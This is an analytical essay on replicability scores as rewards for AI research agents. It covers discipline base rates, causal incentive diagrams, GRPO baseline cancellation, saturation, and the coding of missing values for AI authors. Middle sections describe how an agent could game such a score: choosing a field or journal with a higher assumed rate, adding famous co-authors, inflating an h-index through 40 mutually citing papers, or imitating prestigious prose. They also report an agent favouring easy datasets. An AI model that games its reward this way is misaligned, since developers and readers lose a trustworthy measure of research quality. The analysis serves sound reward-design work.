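The 5-point value for *τ* is an assumption. If *τ* were 10 points, *k* would be 25 and education's rate would be 54.0%, so education would keep about a third of its lead. But the SCORE results suggest a smaller value. The six observed rates have a standard deviation of about 7 points, whereas chance alone would produce about 11 if every discipline had the same true rate. A standard estimate of *τ* from these data is therefore zero, which would give every discipline 49.3%. Six disciplines are too few to rule out modest true differences, so 5 points is a reasonable value. These calculations treat each paper as a single success or failure, but partial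 credit makes the rates somewhat less noisy, so a more exact calculation would leave education a little more of its lead.

### Why a published rate may not fit an agent

Even a precise replication rate for a discipline is based on the papers that people chose to test, and papers written by an AI agent may differ from those.

SCORE tested only positive findings from relatively prominent journals. In a sample of 200 papers, the team estimated that 90% of all claims were statistically significant, so human authors rarely publish anything else. An agent told to report every result would produce many more null results (findings of no clear effect), and these may replicate at a different rate. In the cancer project, 11 of 15 null effects (73%) were again not significant when repeated, while 43% of positive effects replicated. Part of that difference arises because a small or noisy experiment will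 often find nothing whether or not there is an effect. An agent's draft also has not been selected by a journal, and the SCORE team does not know whether less prominent journals would have had higher or lower rates.

Practical constraints then determined which of the eligible papers researchers could test. SCORE drew 1,500 papers at random, but teams started work on only 198 and finished 164. They completed 58 of the 369 eligible psychology papers (16%) and 13 of the 172 in education (8%). In the Reproducibility Project, the articles that no team took on often needed unusual participants, such as macaques or people with autism, or equipment such as brain scanners. The cancer team planned to repeat 193 experiments and completed 50. One obstacle, according to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, was that only 4 of the 193 had publicly available data for calculating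 effect sizes and planning sample sizes.

The published rates apply to studies that were practical to repeat. The SCORE team says more expensive research could plausibly be more replicable, less replicable or about the same. The psychology rate may be a reasonable starting point for an agent that runs online experiments, like the one Wehr and colleagues built, because most of SCORE's psychology replications collected new data. The education rate would be less suitable for an agent that runs classroom experiments, because most of the education replications used existing datasets.

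The success criterion affects replication rates more than the discipline does. The spread across SCORE's 13 criteria (28.6% to 74.8%) is more than twice the gap between the highest and lowest disciplines. Changing the criterion can also change the order of the disciplines. Economics had the lowest share of significant replications, but its replications found the largest effects, with a median correlation of 0.13. The order of social and cognitive psychology is more consistent. In the Reproducibility Project, cognitive findings did better than social ones on every criterion for which the Open Science Collaboration gives separate results, which is another reason to take that difference seriously. A base rate calculated by one criterion will bias a score meant to predict replication by a different one.

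Finally, people wrote all of these papers, and SCORE's date from 2009 to 2018. Even for human research, it is hard to tell how replication rates change over time. Gordon and colleagues' forecasters expected the rate to rise from 43% for papers from 2009 and 2010 to 55% for those from 2017 and 2018, but SCORE found no significant effect of publication year (P = 0.14). An AI agent may collect larger samples than a typical researcher, which would make its findings more likely to replicate, or try many more analyses and report the best one, which would make them less likely to replicate. None of the projects described here tested a paper by an AI agent, so they cannot show which effect is stronger.

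### The case for using base rates

It can still be reasonable in principle to use a field's base rate. If findings in one field really replicate twice as often as those in another, a forecaster who ignores the field will make errors in a predictable direction. Someone who gave every finding in the Reproducibility Project a 36% chance of replicating would have been, on average, about 11 percentage points too high for social psychology and 14 too low for cognitive psychology. Gordon and colleagues also point out that fields may differ in ways that could affect replication, including their hypotheses, typical effect sizes, methods, policies and biases. A score that cannot measure these factors directly, for instance because it is based only on an abstract, can use the field as a rough substitute.

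Knowing a paper's field helps a forecaster more when true replication rates differ more between fields. In the Reproducibility Project, predicting a 36% chance of replication for every finding gives a Brier score of 0.231, and predicting 25% for social and 50% for cognitive psychology improves it to 0.216. In SCORE, using each discipline's own observed rate improves the score only from 0.250 to 0.248. Both calculations overstate the benefit of knowing the field, because they use rates that nobody knew until the replications were finished.

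For human papers, a score that lacks better information about the studies may benefit from distinguishing social from cognitive psychology, but the six broad disciplines add almost nothing. Using a field's replication rate to reward an agent requires more caution, partly because an agent that can choose its field could raise its reward through that choice alone. A developer who wants to include the field's rate should estimate it from many papers like the agent's own, using the same criterion as the score, and shrink it toward the overall rate. For the six SCORE disciplines, that currently means starting every paper close to 49%.

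## Why can an agent not game a fixed feature, and when does that protection fail?

An agent cannot game a fixed feature because nothing it does changes the feature's value. A famous supervisor may raise the score, but by the same amount for every paper the agent could write for that task, so the supervisor's fame gives the agent no reason to prefer one paper to another. The protection fails when the agent can choose the value, for example by moving to a field with a higher assumed replication rate. It also fails when the agent can imitate whatever usually goes with a high value.

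### The causal condition

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, work this out with causal influence diagrams. A diagram has a node for the agent's decision, a node for its reward and nodes for everything relevant in between. An arrow means that one node directly influences another. They prove that an agent can have an incentive to control a feature only if the arrows lead from its decision to the feature and on to the reward:

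decision → feature → reward

Their test is whether the expected reward would change if the agent's decision could affect the feature while everything else stayed the same. If no arrows lead from the decision to the feature, the decision can't change the feature, or the reward through it. If no arrows lead from the feature to the reward, the agent may still change the feature as a side effect, but gains nothing by it.

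One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The user's existing opinions affect the clicks, but the system cannot change them. It can change the opinions the user holds after reading the posts, and those also affect clicks, so it could gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions and make clicks easier to predict. They suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences.

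A supervisor's h-index is like the user's original opinions. The agent would score higher if it could raise the h-index, but writing the paper differently doesn't change it. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the h-index has "value of control", but the agent has no incentive to control it.

The diagram shows whether an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. The developer also has to know the causal links to draw it correctly. A developer who forgets that the agent can edit the title page will leave out an arrow and wrongly conclude that the author features are safe.

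### Gaming and improvement

An incentive to change a feature can be useful. For example, an agent that collects more data to raise its score has done better research. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studies when a scoring rule encourages useful effort rather than gaming. In its main example, a teacher grades students on an exam and homework. Studying raises both scores, cheating raises only the exam score, and looking up answers raises only the homework score.

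Suppose an hour of studying adds 0.6 points to both a student's exam and homework scores, while an hour of cheating on the exam or looking up homework answers adds 1 point to that score alone. If the exam and homework count equally, studying adds 0.6 to the final grade and either shortcut adds 0.5, so students study. If the exam counts for 90%, cheating adds 0.9 and students cheat. If studying adds only 0.4 to each score, no choice of weights will get students to study, because splitting the hour between the two shortcuts adds 0.5 to both scores. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that a scoring rule can encourage the intended effort unless people can get better scores by shifting that effort into other activities.

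If a person's behavior cannot affect the outcome of a rule, they cannot game it, but the rule also gives them no reason to improve. The same is true of fixed features in a replicability score. They may make the score more accurate, but any incentive to do good research has to come from features the agent can change.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, call a change an improvement if it raises the true outcome that the score predicts, and gaming if it raises only the score. For a research agent, that outcome is whether the finding replicates.

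Under this definition, the same feature can encourage improvement or gaming. A small p-value does not make an effect real, but rewarding small p-values will encourage better research if the easiest way to get one is to study a real effect in a larger sample. If the agent can instead try twenty analyses and report the best, the reward will encourage gaming. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a score that reliably encourages improvement is as hard as working out cause and effect. A model can therefore predict replication well in existing papers and still give an agent bad incentives.

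### Why a fixed offset cancels in training

Suppose the reward for a draft is *f*(*x*) + *g*(*z*), where *x* stands for the features the agent can change and *z* for the features fixed by the task. Then *g*(*z*) is the same for every draft of that task.

In policy-gradient training, a developer samples drafts from the agent, scores them and adjusts the agent's parameters to make high-scoring drafts more likely. Let π(*d*) be the probability that the agent writes draft *d*, and let ∇ log π(*d*) be the direction of adjustment that makes *d* more likely. The average adjustment is:

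E[(*f*(*x*) + *g*(*z*)) ∇ log π(*d*)] = E[*f*(*x*) ∇ log π(*d*)] + *g*(*z*) E[∇ log π(*d*)]

The last average is zero:

E[∇ log π(*d*)] = Σ π(*d*) ∇ log π(*d*) = Σ ∇π(*d*) = ∇ Σ π(*d*) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible drafts add up to 1, so training can make one draft more likely only by making others less likely. Giving every draft the same bonus therefore makes no draft more likely.

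Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the general result for any quantity that is independent of the agent's response once the task is given. Developers rely on this result when they subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, to make training less noisy. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) adds that a baseline that depends on the response biases training.

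The offset adds zero only on average. With a single sampled draft, a large offset still makes the adjustment noisier. Comparing several drafts of the same task removes this noise as well. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method of this kind, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent writes a group of drafts, and training uses each draft's reward *r*ᵢ relative to the others. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula:

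*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

If every reward in a group contains the same *g*(*z*), so does the group average, and subtracting that average from each reward removes it. The standard deviation also stays the same, because adding a constant to every reward does not change their spread. In the following example, the developer assigns the field, and the score starts from an assumed replication rate of either 0.49 or 0.63.

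| Draft | *f*(*x*) | Reward if *g*(*z*) = 0.49 | Reward if *g*(*z*) = 0.63 | Reward minus average, in both cases | *A*ᵢ, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.15 | 0.34 | 0.48 | −0.15 | −1.34 |
| B | −0.05 | 0.44 | 0.58 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| C | +0.05 | 0.54 | 0.68 | +0.05 | +0.45 |
| D | +0.15 | 0.64 | 0.78 | +0.15 | +1.34 |

The agent learns the same thing from both sets of rewards. The offset would also cancel if the reward were the share of rival drafts that a draft outscores, as in Tong and colleagues' system, because adding the same amount to both scores does not change which is higher. All this assumes that the score adds *g*(*z*) to the rest rather than, say, multiplying by it.

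Han and Hu point out that the software that generates drafts often assigns them slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the agent. Developers correct for this by giving each draft or word a weight, and they often cap the weights to keep training stable. With capped weights, the average above is no longer exactly zero, so a constant added to every reward can affect training. Subtracting the group average prevents this because it removes the constant before the weights are applied. Capping can cause other errors, but their size does not depend on the constant.

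### Choosing a field with a higher assumed rate

Suppose the agent can choose the field, and the developer has used the unadjusted SCORE rates of 0.49 for psychology and 0.63 for education. The agent can then gain 0.14 by switching from psychology to education, without doing better work.

If draft B in the table changes its field to education while the others stay in psychology, its reward rises from 0.44 to 0.58 and the group average rises from 0.49 to 0.525. B goes from 0.05 below average to 0.055 above it, so training will make drafts like B more likely. B also overtakes C, even though C has better movable features.

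Shrinking the rates toward the overall average sometimes helps. With education at 0.51 instead of 0.63, B stays below average. But suppose four drafts are equally good, two in each field. With the unadjusted rates, their rewards are 0.07 above or below the average, and dividing by the standard deviation, also 0.07, gives +1 and −1. With the shrunken rates, the differences from the average and the standard deviation are both 0.01, so the result is the same. A tiny bonus for a field can therefore influence training as much as a large one when nothing else separates the drafts. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Han and Hu describe, avoids this by subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation.

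The protection also depends on when the agent chooses its topic. If it chooses one topic and then writes four drafts on it, the field's offset cancels within the group. If it chooses a topic separately for each draft, the offset does not cancel, and the agent can learn to prefer the favored field.

Whether the switch is gaming depends on whether the difference between the fields is real. If education findings really replicate 14 percentage points more often, about 14 more of every 100 findings will hold up after the switch. That is an improvement by Miller and colleagues' definition, though science may still suffer if the agent abandons psychology questions that people need answered. An agent rewarded only for replicability would score highest by confirming what is already well known.

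If the difference is due to chance, the score rises without any improvement in replication. With the shrinkage used earlier, only 1.6 points of education's lead are likely to be real, so about 12% of the agent's gain would reflect more reliable findings.

If the replication rates are outdated, an agent can even raise its score by switching to a field with a lower current rate. A developer relying on the projects from 2015 and 2016 would have assumed rates of 36% for psychology and 61% for economics, so an agent could have raised its score by 0.25 by switching from psychology to economics. In SCORE, economics had a slightly lower rate than psychology, although that difference could be due to chance.

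### How research agents choose topics

None of the studies below trained an agent on a replicability score and checked whether it changed fields. They do show that agents' choices respond to small changes in what people tell them.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) ran the closest controlled experiment in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They asked two AI research systems to choose four of 20 datasets on which to test a method. They had created the datasets, which ranged from easy to extremely hard, and gave them random names so that the systems could not recognize them. In one version, the systems also saw the supposed best score of earlier methods on each dataset, which was higher for easier datasets.

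Without those scores, The AI Scientist v2 picked datasets from the easiest of the five difficulty levels 18.0% of the time, which is close to chance. With the scores, it picked from that level 47.1% of the time. The other system, Agent Laboratory, showed no preference for easy datasets and mostly took the first four on the list. A published replication rate for each field would give an agent similar information about where scores are high. But this experiment involved instructions rather than training, and the models are now more than a year old.

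The researchers also tested whether a language model could detect flawed choices like these. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper and 74% when also given the system's logs and code. A paper may not show that the agent considered a different field and dropped it.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which newer agents write and choose their own research questions. Fujimura changed the instructions between runs while developing it. When the instructions listed "AI-era problems" as welcome and as a scoring criterion, most of the proposed questions were about AI or AI tools (9 of 16 with one model and 8 of 11 with another). In a later version, he replaced the restriction to computer science with a sentence suggesting societal problems and open data, and 14 of 15 questions were about society or the environment. Other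 parts of the instructions also changed, so these runs cannot isolate the effect of one sentence.

In the five final runs, the agents could choose any societal problem, yet four of the five papers used the same kind of satellite data. The instructions required a recent technology with public data for checking the results, and few sources met those conditions. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI systems commit the McNamara fallacy when choosing problems, attending to what is easy to measure and ignoring the rest. Fujimura's results fit that argument, although his requirements produced part of the pattern.

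Agents also tend to produce a narrow range of ideas even when nobody rewards them for safe ones. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared 219,655 AI-generated ideas with human papers in the same 155 research areas. They measured how much the ideas within each area differed from one another and found 7.5% less variety among the AI ideas. The AI ideas also stayed closer to the agents' starting papers than later human papers did. The researchers assigned the areas, so these results concern variety within a topic rather than the choice of field.

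*IdeaTaste* (2026) also found that agents differ from people mainly within topics. Its agents took up many of the same research directions as people but rarely proposed the same approach. Rewarding safe findings could narrow the range further, but neither study tested this.

### Choosing a venue

A new paper has no journal, so a developer who wants to use venue features might ask the agent to name a target journal. The agent could then raise the score by picking a different name, without changing the paper.

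If a score used Dougherty and Horne's tentative estimate for impact factors (31% in the higher-ranked journal against 50% in the lower-ranked one), an agent could raise its score by 0.19 by naming the lower-ranked journal, without changing the study. Even if the relationship between impact factor and replicability is real, naming a different journal does not make the finding more reliable.

Waiting until a journal accepts the paper makes gaming harder, because the agent must get past editors and reviewers. But it can still choose where to submit, and some journals check very little. According to JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, members of an international committee of medical editors warned in May 2025 that predatory journals invent citation metrics. A developer would therefore have to take journal rankings from an independent source.

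### Adding a well-known co-author

If a paper's two authors each have an h-index of 10, an agent can raise the average to 40 by adding a co-author with an h-index of 100. The new co-author might improve the study by finding mistakes in the analysis, but if they contribute only their name, the study is no more reliable than before.

Some people already attach prestigious names to AI-written papers without permission. In *False authorship*, Spinellis (2025) investigated a journal that had published an AI-generated article under his name. He found that the journal had also falsely attributed articles to researchers from prestigious institutions, apparently to improve its own standing.

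机器之心's *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026), a Chinese news report on an investigation by *Times Higher Education*, describes several journals that falsely listed famous AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, as authors. Alan Said, a computer scientist in Gothenburg, complained about a paper that carried his name. The journal kept the paper but replaced his name with someone else's, and two days later the name changed again. A score based on author reputation could have given that paper three different values in a few days, although its text stayed the same.

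In these cases, people wanted to promote journals, not to raise a replicability score, and the reports do not describe an agent adding names on its own initiative. But they show that a name on a title page does not prove who wrote the paper. Spinellis recommends stronger identity checks in the systems that register papers and researchers. These checks would also make it harder for an agent to invent an author list.

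An agent could also raise the h-index of an author it already has. The h-index is fixed for any one paper, but not necessarily over a long series of them. Suppose the agent writes 40 papers for one researcher, and each cites all the earlier ones. The first paper then has 39 citations, the second 38, and the twentieth 20. If a scholarly database counts them all, the researcher has an h-index of 20 without a citation from anyone else. At the $114 of computing per paper that Wehr and colleagues reported, the 40 papers would cost about $4,600, not counting data. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* describes a network that used language models to rephrase other people's research and posted it as preprints to inflate citation counts.

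### Writing like a prestigious group

A score can depend on prestige even if the agent has no access to the author list. If papers from leading groups share a style, a model trained on their text may give that style a higher score. The agent cannot change a group's reputation, but it can copy the style, so in Everitt and colleagues' terms it has a path to the score through the writing.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, show how such a signal can fail. They studied 2.1 million preprints, used software to detect which abstracts AI had probably helped write, and measured writing complexity by the length of sentences and words. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they were flagged as AI-assisted. The same reversal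 appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

A model trained on the human papers would thus give a bonus for complex writing, which an AI agent can produce with almost no effort. Among the AI-assisted papers, that bonus would go to the papers reviewers liked least. The study did not examine whether the findings replicated or whether anyone deliberately imitated prestigious groups, and its data end in June 2024, so newer models may write differently.

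Kusumegi and colleagues expect that editors who can no longer judge papers by their prose may rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. If a developer likewise gave these features more weight in a replicability score, an agent could gain more by adding a famous name.

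## How can an input that never changes still distort the score?

If an unchanging input only adds a fixed amount to the score, it doesn't affect comparisons between an agent's drafts for the same task, but it does affect comparisons between papers by different authors and whether a paper reaches a set minimum score. In many models, the author's reputation also changes how much a better study raises the score. A further problem is that an AI author has no career record, so the software fills the gaps with default values.

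### Thresholds and comparisons

Many models add up the evidence as log-odds and then convert the total into a probability. If *p* is the probability, the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, and log-odds of 1 correspond to about 0.73.

Suppose two papers have identical content that contributes 0.5 in log-odds, which by itself would give a score of 0.62. One has a famous author with an offset of +0.5, and the other has an unknown author with an offset of −0.5. Their total log-odds are 1 and 0, so they score 0.73 and 0.50. A laboratory that releases only papers scoring above 0.6 will release the famous author's paper and hold back the other. The unknown author needs content that would score 0.71 by itself to pass, while the famous author needs only 0.48.

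This would be reasonable if famous authors' findings replicated 23 percentage points more often, but the studies of author reputation give little support for a difference that large.

The same offsets can misdirect a replication budget. According to *Systematizing confidence in open research and evidence (SCORE)* (2026), the program aims for scores that guide attention and resources toward claims needing further assessment. A funder that retests only papers scoring below 0.6 would retest the unknown author's paper but not the famous author's. The funder might then learn that the scores were too low for unknown authors, but it would have no new data on whether they were too high for famous ones.

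Small offsets matter when scores are close together. In the artificial market that Chakravorti and colleagues ran, the 30 prices spanned only 0.7 in log-odds. Adding one log-odds unit, the gap between the two authors above, to the lowest-priced paper would have put it ahead of all the others. If a funder had retested the ten lowest-priced papers, an offset of −0.1 (about two percentage points) could have moved any one of the next eight into that group.

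Readers could face the same problem when searching for papers. *Integrating measures of replicability into scholarly search* (2023) used a market price based on the 41 features as a confidence score for published findings. Search results usually mix papers by many authors, so differences between the authors' offsets would affect any ranking by that score.

Comparisons between human and AI research are especially vulnerable to this distortion. If human papers get +0.5, AI papers get −0.5 and their content is equally good, the human papers will score 0.73 and the AI papers 0.50. Someone could conclude that AI research is 23 percentage points less likely to replicate. Adding more papers would make that estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

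A threshold can also stop an agent from learning. Suppose the reward is 1 for a score above 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and the agent writes four drafts whose content is worth 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 in log-odds. With no offset, the two better drafts pass. With an offset of +0.5 all four pass, and with −0.5 all four fail. With either offset, all four drafts get the same reward, so the agent gets no information about which are better.

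### Saturation

Converting log-odds into a probability compresses differences near 0 and 1. A one-unit improvement in log-odds raises the score by 0.23 for a paper that starts at 0 (from 0.50 to 0.73), but by only 0.03 for a paper that starts at 3 (from 0.95 to 0.98). If a famous author's name raises the starting log-odds, an agent working under that name can therefore get a much smaller increase for the same improvement.

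GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which largely restores the lost reward. In this example, the agent writes the same four drafts for an author with no offset and for one with an offset of 3.

| Draft | Content (log-odds) | Score, offset 0 | Score, offset 3 | *A*ᵢ, offset 0 | *A*ᵢ, offset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3 | 0.426 | 0.937 | −1.34 | −1.42 |
| B | −0.1 | 0.475 | 0.948 | −0.45 | −0.36 |
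| C | +0.1 | 0.525 | 0.957 | +0.45 | +0.52 |
| D | +0.3 | 0.574 | 0.964 | +1.34 | +1.26 |

The gap between the best and worst drafts shrinks from 0.149 to 0.027, but the values used in training (*A*ᵢ) hardly change. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper about training recommendation systems, gives the general rule that adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves these values unchanged. If the drafts are similar, compression near 0.95 is close to multiplication by a small number.

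The result is different if the developer divides by the standard deviation of a whole batch, which contains many groups. According to the same paper, each group's weight in training, measured by its squared values, is then proportional to the variance of its rewards. The famous author's group in the table would have about one twenty-ninth of the other group's weight, so an agent that works for both authors would learn mainly from the unknown author's tasks.

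When GRPO scales small score differences back up, it magnifies errors along with the real differences. Suppose each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, perhaps because irrelevant wording affects it. With no offset, the errors reverse the order of drafts B and C about 4% of the time. With an offset of 3, they do so about 37% of the time, and even the best and worst drafts change places 17% of the time.

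Rounding can do similar damage. With the larger offset, drafts C and D both score 0.96 if the model reports two decimal places. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* also shows that when seven of eight rewards are equal and the eighth is one rounding step higher, GRPO gives the eighth response the same value as a single complete success among seven failures, however small the step.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested how dividing by the standard deviation affects real training runs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model that gave continuous, noisy scores. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on a general test of response quality, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing. The division made little difference on mathematics problems, where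 answers were scored as right or wrong. A replicability score is more like the noisy reward.

*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for AI agents, derives a similar result mathematically. For a given amount of noise in the rewards, dividing by the standard deviation makes training updates noisier as the variation within a group falls. An error that enters before the model converts log-odds into a probability shrinks along with the real differences, so the drafts keep the same order. The damage comes from errors that enter afterward, such as rounding. A developer who can read the log-odds can avoid saturation by using them as the reward.

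With a pass/fail reward, the division can give too much weight to tasks with extreme offsets. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for large groups, GRPO weights an improvement in the pass rate *p* by 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). That weight is 2 when half the drafts pass and 4.6 when 95% pass, so a famous author's offset could make an extra percentage point count more than twice as much in training. Dr. GRPO gives every percentage point the same weight.

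Saturation is probably a modest problem for today's more cautious scores. At 0.76, the highest price in Chakravorti and colleagues' artificial market, a small improvement still raises the score 73% as much as it would at 0.50. Saturation becomes a serious problem for models that give many papers scores above 0.9.

### Interactions

Reputation can also change which improvements earn the most. Suppose an agent has time either to collect a larger sample or to explain its method more clearly, and a neural network gives these rewards in log-odds:

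| Named author | Larger sample | Clearer method |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Famous | +0.2 | +0.5 |

The agent will learn to collect more data for the unknown author and to polish the prose for the famous one. It can't change the author's reputation, but that reputation determines what it learns. Subtracting the group average or dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because neither changes which draft scores higher.

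An interaction adds a term, *h*(*x*, *z*), to the additive score *f*(*x*) + *g*(*z*). This term depends on both the movable features *x* and the fixed features *z*, so it differs between drafts and does not cancel when their scores are compared.

Wu and colleagues tested ten kinds of model on the 41 features, and several of them can contain such interactions. Their random forest had 200 trees, each with at most two levels of splits. A tree could first split papers by the authors' citations and then split only those by less cited authors by the number of hypothesis tests. Reporting fewer tests could then change that tree's prediction for a less cited author but not for a highly cited one. Their logistic regression gives each feature a single weight, so the same reduction in tests changes the log-odds equally for every author.

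Chakravorti and colleagues' market also allows interactions between features, because each artificial trader responds only to papers similar to its own. Changing the author's h-index can bring in different traders, which may react differently to the same p-value. Neither team reported how much prestige changed the credit their systems gave to other features.

With so little training data, a model can easily learn an interaction that does not exist. Suppose a developer divides Wu and colleagues' 139 papers into four equal groups of about 35, by whether the authors are well known and whether the study has a desirable feature, such as a large sample. The estimated benefit of the feature has a standard error of about 12 percentage points for each type of author, and the difference between the two benefits has a standard error of about 17. Chance alone could therefore make a large sample look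 much more valuable for one type of author than for the other.

Some interactions may be real in human research. For instance, an inexperienced team might benefit more from a larger sample if its measurements are less precise. But if the same agent runs two studies in the same way, there is no reason to value extra participants differently because of the name on the title page.

### The record of an AI author

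Suppose a developer scores a new paper before any person has signed it, so an AI agent is its only author. Under Wu and colleagues' rules, the record would look roughly like this:

| Feature | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of authors | 1 | Only the agent's name appears |
| Average h-index, publications and citations | 0 | The agent has no earlier papers |
| Share of self-citations | 0 | It has no earlier work to cite |
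| University rank | 2 | No university matches |
| Paper's citations | 0 | The paper is new |
| Citations per year | 0, if the software corrects the formula | The formula divides 0 citations by 0 years |
| Journal rank (SJR) | 0 | The database returns no journal |
| Open access | No | This is the default |

Some of these zeros are accurate, such as the citation count of a new paper, while others only mean that the software found nothing. The zero for self-citations is accurate, but it could have a large effect because self-citations came first in Wu and colleagues' ranking of features.

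Universities ranked from 1 to 100 get a university value of 1 minus their rank divided by 100, so first place gets 0.99, 50th gets 0.50 and 100th gets 0. Universities below 100th place get 2, as do papers whose affiliation the software cannot match. An agent with no university therefore gets 2, which is higher than the top-ranked university's 0.99.

A linear model multiplies this value by a single weight. If the weight is +0.5 in log-odds and the paper would otherwise score 0.50, the paper scores 0.62 with the top university, 0.50 with the 100th-ranked one and 0.73 with no university. If the weight is −0.5, the scores are 0.38, 0.50 and 0.27. With no university, the agent gets an undeserved bonus or penalty about twice as large in log-odds as the top university's.

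The code can also distort the scores of human-written papers. Suppose the training data contain three equal-sized groups of papers. Papers from the top 50 universities replicate 50% of the time, those from the next 50 replicate 45% of the time, and the rest replicate 40% of the time. The average university values in these groups are 0.75, 0.25 and 2. The best-fitting straight line predicts replication rates of 46%, 48% and 41%, which puts the top 50 below the next 50. The papers coded 2 lie so far from the others that they largely determine the line's slope.

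Wu and colleagues also tried rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1. If the training values run from 0 to 2, the top university gets 0.495 and an AI author gets 1, so the misleading order remains. A decision tree can avoid this problem by putting every paper coded 2 in a separate branch, but that branch will still combine universities ranked below 100th, names the software failed to recognize, and authors with no university.

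### Filling in or marking missing values

The usual alternatives are to fill in a plausible value (imputation) or to add an indicator, an extra input that is 1 if the value is missing and 0 otherwise.

Imputation might give the AI author the average university value. Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019) prove in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* that filling in a constant can lead to the best possible predictions if there is enough data, the model is flexible, the developer uses the same constant in training and scoring, and whether a value is missing carries no information about the outcome. A linear model trained on 139 papers is not flexible enough and has too little data.

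They also give an example of the error that can result from training only on complete records and filling gaps later. Suppose a feature is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the average outcome is its square. When the feature is missing, the best prediction is 1/3, but filling in the average value, 0.5, gives 1/4. A model trained only on people with known career records could make a similar error when it scores an agent using an average h-index in place of the missing one.

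An indicator solves the problem with the university code. The developer can replace the 2 with 0 and give the unranked papers their own offset. In the example with three groups, the model can then correctly predict 50%, 45% and 40%. *Imputation for prediction* (2024) found that indicators generally improved predictions, even when values were missing purely at random. Shuffling the indicators, so that they no longer showed which values were missing, made predictions worse for all but one type of model.

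A missing-value indicator trained on human papers reflects what missing values mean for human authors. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives an example from emergency medicine. A patient with a severe brain injury may be unable to tell doctors which medicines they take, so a missing medication record raises the predicted probability of such an injury. That inference would be wrong if the record were missing because a computer had failed. Similarly, an AI author would be assigned the 40% replication rate of humans at unranked universities, although its university is missing for a different reason.

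*Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) warns that both imputation and indicators can become less accurate when the pattern of missing values changes after training. An AI author would change that pattern drastically. In Wu and colleagues' data, 96% of papers had fewer than ten default values, but a new paper by an AI author would have a zero or a default for more than 20 of the 41 features.

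Testing the model on complete human records would not reveal this problem. In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) compared several methods in simulations and in data on lung surgery patients. They concluded that developers should build and test a model with the same imputation method if it will have to handle missing values in use. Otherwise the test can give a misleading estimate of the model's accuracy. Using the same method would still not be enough here, because they assumed that the test patients resembled those the model would later be used on.

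### Papers outside the training data

An AI author's record also lies outside the range of the training data. For example, Wu and colleagues' training papers were all at least a few years old and had appeared in journals. If a paper is zero years old and has no journal, a linear model will extend its trend to that paper, while a tree will treat it like the most similar training papers, even if they are not very similar.

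Newer models for tabular data still struggle with such cases. *TabularMath* (2026) tested nine methods on calculations with exact answers. One of them, TabPFN v2.5, is pretrained to make predictions from tables. Its share of exactly correct answers fell from 39.5% to 7.8% when most answers were outside the training range, and 16 times as much training data improved this by only 0.4 percentage points. Its estimates still followed the general trend fairly well. A replicability score doesn't need to be exact and always stays between 0 and 1, so these figures don't predict how much accuracy it would lose, but they do show that more data of the same kind may not solve the problem.

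The replication competition gives weaker but more direct evidence. Fewer teams beat a constant prediction of 0.5 in the third round, when the Center for Open Science switched from social and behavioral claims to claims about health behavior. The change of subject may have made prediction harder, but that round also had six new teams and far fewer claims.

A model can instead decline to score unfamiliar papers. *Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration* (Chakravorti, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier market in which traders could choose not to buy shares in papers unlike their training data. Traders took part for only about a third of the papers, and the market classified 89.4% of those correctly. Someone deciding which findings to trust can send the remaining papers to human reviewers. Declining to score is less useful for training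 an agent, which still needs a reward for each unscored draft.

### Which uses are harmed most?

The ranking below is a judgment based on the examples above. It assumes that one agent in training always writes for the same author and receives the score itself as its reward, and that the agents being compared write for different authors.

| Use of the score | Most harmful | Second | Third | Least harmful |
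|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training one agent | Interactions | Saturation | Missing values | Thresholds and comparisons |
| Comparing agents | Thresholds and comparisons | Missing values | Interactions | Saturation |
| Deciding what to trust | Missing values | Thresholds and comparisons | Interactions | Saturation |

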